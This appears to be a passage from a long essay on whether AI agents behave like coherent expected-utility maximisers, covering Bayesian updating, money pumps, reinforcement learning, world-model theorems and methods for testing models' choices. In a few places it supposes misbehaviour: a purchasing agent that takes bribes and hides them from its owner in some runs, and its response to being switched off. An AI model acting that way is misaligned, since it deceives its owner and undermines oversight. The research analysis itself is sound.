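The agent conditionalizes perfectly, yet its beliefs never settle and swing between ever more extreme errors. Over the 40 deliveries it favours the wrong result ten times, whereas always expecting the same result as last time would be wrong three times. More evidence reliably leads a Bayesian agent towards the truth only if the truth, or something close enough to it, was among the hypotheses it considered.

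An agent can't easily add "none of the above" to its list of hypotheses. To conditionalize, it needs to know how likely each observation would be if none of its other hypotheses were true. Demski pointed out in a 2020 talk that "I don't have a good hypothesis" makes no predictions.

### Letting credences change for other reasons

In the talk, Demski defends a way of loosening the theory that Richard Jeffrey called radical probabilism. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains that Jeffrey thought an agent could be justified in changing its beliefs without learning anything for certain. Suppose the purchasing agent gets a crackling phone message that might be about the port strike. The agent isn't certain of the words, but its credence in a strike rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If its credence in a late delivery is 0.8 given a strike and 0.2 otherwise, Jeffrey's rule moves its credence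 in a late delivery from 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Demski prefers an equivalent method called virtual evidence, which specifies how strong the message is as evidence instead of directly setting the new credence. In this example, the message multiplies the odds of a strike by 7/3.

Both methods leave the 0.8 and the 0.2 unchanged. But the agent might realise, just by thinking, that X's supplier hardly uses the port, and lower the 0.8 to 0.3. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that something similar can happen during ordinary learning, when an agent discovers that a claim is true and also changes its view of what makes it true. For example, an agent that hears there is a strike might come to suspect that only the ferry crews have walked out. Demski presents radical probabilism as a lesson of logical induction, where credences change as a reasoner has more time to think.

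A modeller can still describe these changes as conditionalization, as *Superconditioning* (2024) does, by using a more fine-grained set of possibilities. The propositions this description conditions on are formal idealisations, and the agent itself need not consider them. If the modeller chooses them after seeing how the credences moved, the description is as uninformative as a utility function over complete histories. Radical probabilism leaves the modeller with a probability distribution at each moment, but no fixed rule that predicts the next one from what the agent observes.

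### Whether the ideal is a guide to real agents

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that the Bayesian ideal is the wrong starting point for understanding real agents, so these failures can't be dismissed by saying that real agents only approximate it. He imagines a lookup table that stores the best action for every sequence of inputs over the next million years. It would behave like an ideal superintelligent agent, but studying it would teach us little about advanced AI, because it doesn't think. Ngo believes the ideal Bayesian reasoner has the same flaw. To be sure of including the truth, it has to consider every computer program that might describe the universe and work out what each one predicts. That is a different activity from reasoning, even if the answers agree in the limit.

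Ngo adds that people would reason worse if they imitated an ideal Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion from its old evidence, so it never changes its mind by rethinking something it saw last year. It gives some credence to every far-fetched hypothesis, carries its credences to infinitely many digits, and gains nothing by making predictions before it sees the results. When Bayesians recommend only the sensible habits, such as starting from base rates, Ngo thinks they are using common sense to select them. He does accept that a subjective probability is a function of prior beliefs and evidence, and that we should score it for accuracy.

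A commenter on the essay compares the ideal to the Carnot engine, an abstract engine with the greatest possible efficiency. Thermodynamic equations don't improve an engine by themselves, but a good engine designer should know them. Another commenter describes using the theory this way on a large company's spelling checker. Underneath years of patches, the program multiplied a prior probability by the strength of the evidence. It raised two of the terms to different powers, for no reason the commenter could see. The powers came from a fitting process in which the test data overlapped with the training data. Fixing that and making the powers equal improved the program considerably.

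The spelling checker supports a modest version of the reply, that the theory can describe one part of a system well enough to reveal a fault in it. Someone studying how two agents bargain also needs a model of what each wants and expects, and probabilities are a convenient way to represent those expectations. Ngo's argument is much stronger against using the ideal alone to predict how a whole agent will reason about matters that neither it nor its designers foresaw.

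### When one distribution is a fair model

The easiest case is a system whose engineers gave it an explicit distribution. They can read off its credences, though they still have to check that its actions follow from them. They can keep the distribution small by assuming that most things are independent. For instance, if each proposition after the first depended directly on just one other, the robot with opinions about 50 propositions could store its credences as 99 numbers instead of a quadrillion.

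For any other system, the modeller has to look at each choice. Suppose the purchasing agent's evidence supports any credence between 0.75 and 0.9 that X's supplier will be on time. The agent prefers X to Y, which is worth 7, whenever its credence is above 0.7, so a modeller who assigns it a credence of 0.8 will predict its choice correctly. If Y's supplier improves the offer to 8.5, the threshold rises to 0.85, which is inside the range, so the prediction depends on a precise credence that the agent may not have. A single distribution is a fair model of one choice when every credence the agent might act on leads to the same act. If different credences lead to different acts, the modeller can offer the agent bets like Ellsberg's and see whether its choices fit a single probability.

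The agent should also have finished any calculation relevant to the choice, or be unable to do more before acting. If its opinion can affect the outcome, the model has to include that effect, as with the firms that copy the published forecast.

Predicting a series of choices also requires that the agent keep its records, that the modeller know what the agent might observe and how it will respond, and that the agent's hypotheses include something close to the truth. The last requirement is the hardest to check in advance. A practical sign that it isn't met is that the agent grows very confident and then reverses itself, as the purchasing agent did at 13 deliveries and again at 40. When that happens, the modeller should stop relying on the distribution, even if every individual update was correct.

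## Whether training and competition produce coherent agents

A money pump shows that an agent could lose something by violating an axiom. It predicts how real agents will behave only if some process corrects or removes the agents that lose. With software, developers fix faults, training adjusts a system towards higher scores, and customers drop products that waste their money. How much coherence these processes produce depends on which faults they penalise and how often.

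### Incoherence as a source of pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, responds to Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. She agrees, but thinks coherence can make a behaviour less likely without ruling it out. She also argues that an agent's behaviour comes from something inside it. If its preferences conflict, it has a reason to change them, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits all its behaviour.

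One of her examples is an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evening-only access, though the $5 membership had no such restriction. If the bot wants a good membership and wants to save money, but weighs the two differently each time it compares them, it is wasting money by its own standards. Perhaps, though, it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, in which case it wasn't.

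Grace thinks such waste could lead the agent to reform itself, its makers or a selection process to correct it, or more coherent agents to outcompete it. She discusses only self-reform in detail. She guesses that it usually makes an agent more goal-directed, meaning that the agent more consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Suppose an agent doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a price of about 12 than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of purchases. Once it has settled on a price, it no longer works for an outcome on one occasion and against it on the next.

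The gym example supports this better than the balls example does. A range of acceptable prices can be a preferential gap, and an agent with foresight that never accepts less than it turned down loses nothing by keeping its gaps. A related doubt, from a commenter on Grace's essay, is that an agent might deal with a particular money pump by adding a simple rule against that series of trades, which would relieve the pressure without changing its preferences.

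Shah replied that he had been attacking a different argument, that an intelligent system must care about something. He agrees that coherence arguments apply to a system that already cares about fairly simple things, though he doesn't know how strong their effect is. He considers the step from intelligence to having any goals much weaker. He finds it plausible that a superintelligent expert system wouldn't care about anything, and questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did. By the end of the exchange, he and Grace largely agreed that some pressure turns weak goals into strong ones, and that it probably doesn't act on systems with no goals.

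Richard Ngo objects that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to be internally coherent. Grace needs preferences that are separate from behaviour, but she suggests identifying them by looking for whatever tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across many circumstances, which relies on behaviour again. Ngo compares utility to a video game character's health points. Such a score might help a doctor decide whom to treat first, but nobody could design an artificial liver by trying to maximise its health points.

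This objection is strongest against predictions that an agent will rewrite itself, since those depend on what is inside the agent. The objection matters less when the pressure to change the agent comes from its owner. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but whose bot pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday. The bot may be consistent, but the owner still has a reason to fix it.

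Grace doesn't claim to know how strong any of these pressures are. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure on humans can't have been overwhelming. But engineers have given computers some abilities far faster than evolution gave them to us, so humans are only a rough guide to machines.

### Why a capable system might stay exploitable

Bales examines the premise that advanced AI will avoid being exploited. The argument for it is that people will put enormous effort into making these systems competent, the market will select the most capable ones, and AI will help to improve them. Bales agrees that this should make systems less exploitable, but doubts that it will remove every exploitable preference.

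He points out that company boards are under heavy competitive pressure and yet often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | C | A | B |
| Bob | A | B | C |
| Carol | B | C | A |

A company board can have cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are transitive. For example, a board of three can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because nobody exploits the cycles much or because voting has advantages that outweigh them. An AI system could have the same fault if its developer had three models vote on every purchase, and the developer could have equally good reasons for using voting.

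Greater intelligence may also make the axioms harder to satisfy. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying them, while humans violate them. One explanation is that an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. An agent that distinguishes 50 outcomes has 19,600 sets of three in which its preferences could form a cycle, and an agent that distinguishes 500 has more than 20 million. Bales treats the evidence from the boards and the animals as only suggestive.

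His main argument weighs the benefit of immunity to money pumps against its drawbacks. The benefit is small if few exploiters have the knowledge and goods to run a money pump. One drawback is that effort spent removing inconsistencies could have gone into something else. For example, a trading system that understands the stock market poorly will lose money to better-informed traders, however coherent it is, so its developers may do better to teach it about markets.

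Coherence can also require a lot of computation. Suppose the purchasing agent has to find the most valuable combination of 60 services that its budget allows. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 36 years. Better methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast for every problem of this kind. So the agent might follow a simple rule instead, buying whatever gives the most value per dollar until it can't afford anything else.

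| Service | Price | Value | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | $5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | $5 | 7 | 1.4 |

With $10 to spend, the agent buys A and then can't afford B or C, so it gets a value of 9. Given a direct choice between A alone and B with C, it would have taken the pair, for a value of 14. The agent's rule makes it choose something it ranks below an available alternative.

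Bales thinks some researchers draw too strong a conclusion from such problems when they say that no agent can behave even as if it maximised expected utility. An agent can maximise expected utility over a coarse list of possibilities that ignores some distinctions, or it can use shortcuts to find an act that is close to the best one. It can also be coherent in just the situations it meets most often.

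He therefore replaces the premise with a weaker one, that competence pushes AI systems to behave more like agents that avoid exploitation, mostly in situations they are likely to encounter and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. This is plausible, and it gives a modeller some reason to expect the purchasing agent to choose coherently among ordinary contracts, but much less reason to expect coherent choices the first time a clerk tries to switch it off.

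### What reinforcement learning selects for

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Since the reward is a single number, it ranks all the results that occur in training, without gaps or cycles. An agent that earned the highest possible average reward would behave, in the situations it trained on, like an expected utility maximiser with the reward as its utility function. So training creates pressure towards coherent behaviour.

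The pressure to remove an inconsistency depends on how often it causes a loss. Suppose a cycle in the purchasing agent's preferences loses it $60 whenever it meets a certain series of offers, which appears in one training episode in a million. The average loss is $0.00006 per episode. If earnings typically vary by $100 between episodes, a developer who compared only average earnings would need trillions of episodes to notice the fault. An algorithm that learns from each episode separately could correct the fault sooner, but only after the agent has met those offers.

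Training also can't distinguish between agents that earn the same reward. If Y was always worth 7 in training, for instance, an agent that calculates expected utilities would have earned the same reward as the one that signs X after eight punctual deliveries in ten. The trained system's behaviour when Y improves then depends on other things, such as which rule was easier to learn. Bales therefore suggests that trained systems may approximate expected utility maximisers only in environments similar to their training environment. Competition between products has the same limitation, because customers can reward only the behaviour they see.

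Developers may not want a system that weighs everything against everything else. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that there are substantial safety reasons to program absolute constraints into advanced systems, so that they refuse to use certain means whatever their goal. The proposal follows moral theories on which curing any number of headaches could not justify a killing.

A reward that depends only on outcomes works against such a constraint. If a bribe leads the purchasing agent to a contract that scores better, the reward reinforces taking the bribe. To train the agent to refuse, a developer has to penalize taking bribes, whatever the outcome.

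Suppose the penalty for taking a bribe is 1,000 and no contract in training is worth more than 10. One agent might learn to treat taking a bribe as a loss of 1,000, while another might learn never to take a bribe or accept any risk of taking one. They earn the same reward in training. But if someone later offers a bribe along with a deal worth 5,000, the first agent accepts and the second refuses. The second agent violates continuity, but this did not reduce its reward in training. A modeller who assumed that training had produced an expected utility maximiser would mispredict this agent's behaviour in the case the developer most wanted to predict.

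### What a competent agent must have learned

Some theorems derive facts about an agent from its competence, measured by regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result). Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps its regret low across a large range of changes to that environment. A causal model describes which things influence which, and how strongly.

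Their method finds the point at which the agent switches from one option to another. Suppose X's supplier is on time with probability 0.8, a punctual X is worth 10, a late X is worth 0, and Y is worth 7. Someone tells the purchasing agent that with probability q a strike will force the supplier to be late. X is now worth 10 × 0.8 × (1 − q), so an ideal agent switches from X to Y when q reaches 0.125. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the supplier's original probability of being on time as 7 ÷ (10 × 0.875) = 0.8. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch a little early or late, and the observer's estimate will be between 0.79 and 0.81.

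When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities generally grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable. It covers almost all environments that meet these conditions, except where the numbers happen to cancel exactly.

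The theorem also assumes that the observer already knows the utility function, so the observer can't use it to find out what the agent values. The calculation in the example used the values 10, 0 and 7. If a punctual X were worth 12.5 to the agent, the same switch at 0.125 would imply a probability of 0.64.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the utility function with explicit goals. The agent is given a goal as an instruction, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal's depth is its number of steps. The agent counts as competent if it achieves every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. The environment has finitely many states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them given the agent's actions. The agent can see everything in the environment,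 can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random.

An observer can recover a probability by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the agent must place 100 orders with a supplier, and its first action commits it to either "at most k orders arrive on time" or "more than k orders arrive on time". If the supplier is on time 80% of the time, a competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is 60 and "at most k" when k is 90. It switches when k is near 80, so the observer can infer a probability of about 80%.

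If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the recovered estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When P is 0.8, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent that fails often can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 10%, the error bound is about 0.015, so the estimate could be zero and the agent may have learned nothing about a one-in-a-hundred disaster. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for single-step goals, its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

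They tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and agents that choose partly at random. For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two results would succeed half the time, at least half as often as the best agent, without knowing anything about the supplier. The bound is also looser. With goals of depth 201, a failure rate of 10% and a P of 0.8, it is about 0.07, compared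 with 0.04 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

We can infer a good deal about an agent's predictions from these theorems, but almost nothing about its preferences. For each goal, the agent in the 2025 theorem acts roughly like an expected utility maximiser that assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure, but those utilities come from whoever gives the instruction. The theorem doesn't require the agent to rank one goal above another, or to want anything when nobody has given it a goal. Richens and colleagues state that they assume no axioms of rationality.

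The paper contrasts its result with Savage's theorem, which fits beliefs and utilities to an agent's preferences whether or not the beliefs are true. It may be possible to fit both to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. The paper's theorem recovers the true probabilities of the environment, but doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan or that it has a single probability distribution. The agent's answers to one set of goals might imply that the supplier is on time 78% of the time, and its answers to another set 83%, with both inside the margin of error.

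### Errors that vary between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how current models fail. They wanted to know whether models make the same mistake every time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might, or make different mistakes on different runs. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and close to 1 if its average answer is nearly right.

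Suppose a model writes code for the same task 30 times and passes a certain test 24 times. Its pass rate is 0.8 and its error is 0.2. The squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error incoherence is 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8. On a single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that improved from passing 20% of the time to passing 80% would become four times as error-incoherent. With several tests, the measure can distinguish between models that have the same average pass rate. A model that always passes half of the tests and always fails the rest has an error incoherence of 0, while one that passes each test half the time has an error incoherence of 0.5.

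Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of up to 32 billion parameters, usually running each question at least 30 times. These models all date from 2025, and developers have released several generations since. The tasks were science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety-related behaviour such as self-preservation. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the measure based on probabilities, and they let the Anthropic and OpenAI models state how likely each answer was instead of picking one. They also trained small models, ranging from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function.

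| What changed | Where | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions | All the tasks with a correct answer | Rose |
| Longer runs on the same question | GPQA and SWE-bench | Rose substantially |
| A larger reasoning budget | GPQA | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Larger Qwen3 models | Easy MMLU questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 models | The hardest MMLU questions | Stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend |
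| Larger models imitating the program | Minimising a function | Rose |
| Averaging several answers from o4-mini | GPQA | Fell |

Harder questions tend to take longer, so comparing runs on the same question is more informative. Runs longer than the median had much higher error incoherence than shorter runs, though their accuracy was similar. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the incoherence, because a model may reason for longer on runs where it has become confused. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error incoherence mostly fell slightly.

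Model size also had mixed effects. On easy questions, larger models made fewer and more consistent mistakes. In the imitation task, both bias and variance fell as models grew, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of a smaller error. The paper also includes an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first had ranked them as more intelligent, though these rankings reflect the impressions of only 11 people.

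Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents and less likely to involve consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. One of their reasons is that behaviours that optimise a fixed goal make up a tiny fraction of what a complex system could do. This shows that a system is unlikely to optimise a fixed goal by chance, but developers train AI systems deliberately. Behaviours that do exact arithmetic are also a tiny fraction, and engineers can still design calculators that do it.

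The main problem with the conclusion is that error incoherence doesn't measure whether an agent's preferences are coherent. An agent that is indifferent between X and Y and tosses a coin to choose can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, but its error incoherence is 0.5 if the grader counts only X as correct. An agent with cyclic preferences that pays to make the same cycle of trades on every run violates transitivity, but its error incoherence is 0. Bias also doesn't have to mean that a model has the wrong goal, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time may not know the chemistry.

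Variation between runs can also hide consistency within each run. Suppose the purchasing agent is honest in 27 runs out of 30. In the other three, it takes bribes and competently hides them from its owner until the end of the run. Scored on honesty, its error incoherence is 0.9, so its failures would count as mostly due to inconsistency. But in each of those three runs, the agent coherently pursues a goal that its owner would reject.

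The choice of tasks matters too, because every task with a measured bias has a known target. Hägele and colleagues also think the models' training objectives matched what developers wanted reasonably well. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. For open-ended safety questions, which had no correct answer, they measured only how much the answers differed as text, so two answers that recommended the same thing in different words could count as variation.

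The results do matter for one use of the expected-utility model, predicting what an agent will do in a single long run. If the agent reaches different results from the same starting point, a fitted utility function may describe its average behaviour well but predict individual runs badly. Averaging helps when the task is to answer a question. In the experiment with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. A purchasing agent usually can't average over repeated attempts, because it can't undo a contract it has signed.

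## How to test a system's choices and stated probabilities

A developer can test whether the expected-utility model fits a purchasing agent by offering it choices, asking it for probabilities, and checking whether any utility function and probability distribution would produce its answers. Savage's theorem covers preferences among every act the agent could consider, which nobody can observe, but economists have since proved versions that apply to a short list of observed choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes using these versions to evaluate language models. The developer doesn't have to supply correct answers, because the tests only compare a system's answers with one another. Each theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions, so a system that passes has met every requirement the theory places on those answers. It could still fail when given more questions, or have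 a very bad utility function.

### The procedure

1. Fix one role and one list of options. A language model can play many characters, and Andrews points out that different characters need not have the same credences. Every question in a batch should therefore begin with the same instruction, such as "You buy computing capacity for a mid-sized firm."
2. Vary the wording and the order. The tester first specifies each problem formally, then writes several descriptions of it and presents the options in both orders. If two descriptions of one problem lead to different choices, Andrews counts any resulting inconsistency as a violation. This is the right rule for an agent whose suppliers will word their own offers.
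3. Collect the choices, with repetitions.
4. Fit a utility function, a probability distribution, or both.
5. Use the fit to predict choices that played no part in it.

The third step can take many queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 options ten times each, which took 102,960 queries. A list of 500 options has 124,750 pairs, so testers usually ask about a sample. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, start with random pairs and fit a provisional model. They then ask about pairs the model ranks close together and options with few comparisons, and refit the model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a similar method with 500 items and 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of the possible pairs. Close pairs are harder to predict, so a held-out score from such a sample isn't comparable with a score from random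 pairs.

In the last step, the tester must keep all repetitions of a question on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the rule may be tested on an answer to a question whose other nine answers were used to fit it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, split their data this way. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. They then fitted a rule under which better versions are picked more often. To test it, they compared held-out trials in which the model picked the version with held-out trials in which it didn't. In 91.8% of these pairs, the rule had given the version a higher probability of being picked in the trial where it was picked. When they shuffled the seven versions, the same method still scored 66.4%, because models picked some of the 30 statements less often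 than others. That makes 66.4% a fairer baseline than the 50% expected from guessing.

### Fitting noisy choices

A purchasing agent that picks X over Y 76% of the time doesn't fit a utility function that simply ranks one above the other. A Thurstonian model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, treats each choice as a noisy comparison of utilities. Every time the agent compares options, each option's utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the agent picks the option with the higher draw. The probability that it picks x over y is

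P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Suppose every σ is 1. If the agent picks X over Y 76% of the time and Y over Z 76% of the time, the mean utilities of X, Y and Z must be one unit apart. The model then predicts that the agent will pick X over Z 92% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no set of means fits all three results.

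The tester chooses the means, and sometimes the variances, that make the observed choices most probable. A poor fit may be due to chance in a small sample, so *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) derives a formal test of whether the data come from any such model. If the tester compares every pair, the smallest departure from the model that the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of options and k is the number of comparisons per pair, so quadrupling k halves it.

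Their test assumes that repeated answers are independent and that no option wins nearly always. Language models often break both assumptions. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same question, so asking twenty times provides little more information than asking once.

The fitted utilities also differ in meaning from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which come from choices between gambles. In a Thurstonian fit, the gaps between utilities come from how consistently the agent picks one option over another. The tester therefore has to include gambles among the options, fit their utilities in the same way, and compare each gamble's utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues do this for gambles with stated probabilities and for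 events such as elections, where the model has to estimate the probabilities itself. If the two values differ, either the agent violates expected utility theory or the noise in its choices is a poor measure of the gaps between its utilities.

### What a forced choice can't reveal

Mazeika and colleagues tell the model to respond with only "A" or "B". In one example, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". They therefore average over the two orders, which turns such a pair into a 50–50 result, and report that this greatly improves the fit on held-out choices.

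A preferential gap would produce the same answers, because the agent has to pick a letter and can't answer "I don't rank these". To tell the two apart, the tester has to add the improvement test described earlier to the third step for every pair whose result is near 50–50 or depends on the order. Here, the tester would raise the $3,000 to $3,010 and see whether this settles the choice.

A Thurstonian model can fit an agent's choices well even if the agent has a gap between cars and money. Suppose the agent picks $3,010 over $3,000 98% of the time, but picks either amount over the car only about half the time. The model can fit this by giving the car's utility a huge variance. With means of 0 for $3,000 and the car and 0.3 for $3,010, a σ of 0.1 for the sums of money and a σ of 3 for the car, it predicts that the agent will pick $3,010 over $3,000 98% of the time, $3,000 over the car 50% of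 the time, and $3,010 over the car 54% of the time. Testing an improved car as well can reveal the gap. If the car with a $10 fuel voucher has a mean of 0.3 and a σ of 3, the model predicts that the agent will pick it over the plain car only 53% of the time, whereas an agent with the gap will pick it nearly every time.

Testers also use the word "completeness" for properties that a preferential gap need not affect. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, use a model's decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. But an agent with a preferential gap can still be decisive if it chooses between the options by habit. An agent that is indifferent between them isn't decisive, even though its preferences are complete.

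Ajayi and colleagues come closer to an improvement test with the seven versions they wrote of each statement. If a model picks a statement over some alternative, it should pick a better version at least as often. On average, only 59.5% of the series of seven passed this check, although the fitted rule predicted held-out choices well. The check is strict, because an agent that didn't care about the difference between the versions, and tossed a fair coin in each of its 20 trials per version, would pass only about 0.2% of the time. But they report that models mostly picked the same option in nearly every trial, so coin-tossing can't explain most of the failures. The check also misses gaps, because a series that stays at 50% from the worst version to the best never falls, so it passes.

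### Tests on token probabilities

With some language models, the tester can see how close a choice was without repeating the question. Before a model produces a word or part of a word, called a token, it calculates a score for every token it could produce. These scores are its logits. If uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability that the model produces token i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ), summing over every token j

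*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that this is exactly a random-utility model, in which the logits are the utilities and the temperature sets the amount of noise. If the logit of "A" is 1 higher than that of "B", and other tokens have negligible probability, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Changing the temperature therefore changes the frequencies but not the logit gap. Testers can read the logits of open-weight models, but for most commercial models they have to estimate the gap from repeated answers.

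The formula doesn't show that the model has stable preferences. Any set of numbers from a single prompt can be ranked, so transitivity can fail only across prompts. Buchanan and Foster define six indices for checking whether choices between investment portfolios are consistent.

One index measures label bias. The tester offers the same portfolio as both A and B and calculates

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)]

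If the model answers "A" with probability 0.7 and "B" with probability 0.3, the index is 0.6, while an unbiased model would score 1. Another index measures how much the odds between A and B change when a third portfolio, worse than both, is added. If the odds move from 3:1 to 2:1, they change by a factor of 1.5, and the index is 2/(1 + 1.5) = 0.8. Buchanan and Foster's "completeness" index is the probability that the model answers with one of the labels, which measures whether it follows instructions.

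They also estimate attitudes to risk by assuming that a portfolio's utility is its expected return minus β times its expected squared return. They regress the logit gap on the differences in these two quantities, and β is minus the slope for expected squared return divided by the slope for expected return. The regression includes a constant to remove any bias towards the label A that is the same in every menu, but a bias that changes with the menu would distort the estimate.

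All of this concerns answers the model gives in one token, without reasoning first. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made choices considerably more consistent in the GPT-5.4 family, so a tester should test the system in the mode in which it will run.

### The guaranteed loss from stated probabilities

For beliefs, the tester asks for probabilities of several logically related events. By de Finetti's theorem, an opponent can guarantee a profit exactly when the answers are incoherent, so Andrews measures the incoherence by finding the opponent's best set of bets. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, let bᵢ be the amount that the opponent stakes on it (negative if the opponent bets against it), and let 1ᵢ(ω) be 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 otherwise. The guaranteed loss is

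L = max over b of [ min over ω of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The opponent picks the stakes that maximise its profit in its worst state, and the limit on total stakes keeps the answer finite.

The agent described earlier, with credences of 0.6 in a punctual delivery and 0.5 in a late one, is guaranteed to lose 0.1 on two unit bets, or 0.05 per unit staked. No other set of stakes guarantees a larger loss per unit, so L is 0.05.

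This number is also the smallest error that could explain the answers. If each answer could be off by up to 0.05, the agent's real credences might be 0.55 and 0.45, which are coherent. If the margin were any smaller, no coherent pair would be close enough to the answers. The duality theorem of linear programming implies that the two quantities are equal for any set of events.

The program finds inconsistencies that pairwise checks miss. Suppose the agent gives a port strike a probability of 0.6, a storm 0.5, at least one of them 0.7, and both of them 0.3. Any two of these answers are compatible. But the first two probabilities add up to 1.1 and the other two add up to 1.0, and the sums should be equal. An opponent can make 0.1 on four unit bets, so L is 0.025.

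A computer can solve the program quickly if there aren't too many states. Each unrelated event doubles the number of states, so ten events give 1,024 states and thirty give over a billion. A tester should therefore ask about small groups of related events.

A result of 0 shows only that the probabilities are consistent with each other. The agent could still be badly wrong about how often suppliers are late. It may also act on different probabilities from the ones it states. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities didn't fully explain their choices.

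### Choices from budgets

Afriat's theorem applies to an agent that spends a budget on several goods. The tester sets prices and an income, records what the agent buys, and repeats this with other prices. If the agent buys bundle x when it could have afforded x′, it reveals that it likes x at least as much as x′. If x′ would have left money over, it reveals a strict preference for x. The theorem states that the purchases fit some utility function under which more is always better if and only if the agent never reveals a strict preference for x′ over x when a chain of these comparisons ranks x at least as high as x′. Economists call this condition the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

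Suppose the agent has an income of 10 and buys computing time and storage.

| Prices | What it buys | Cost of its purchase | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

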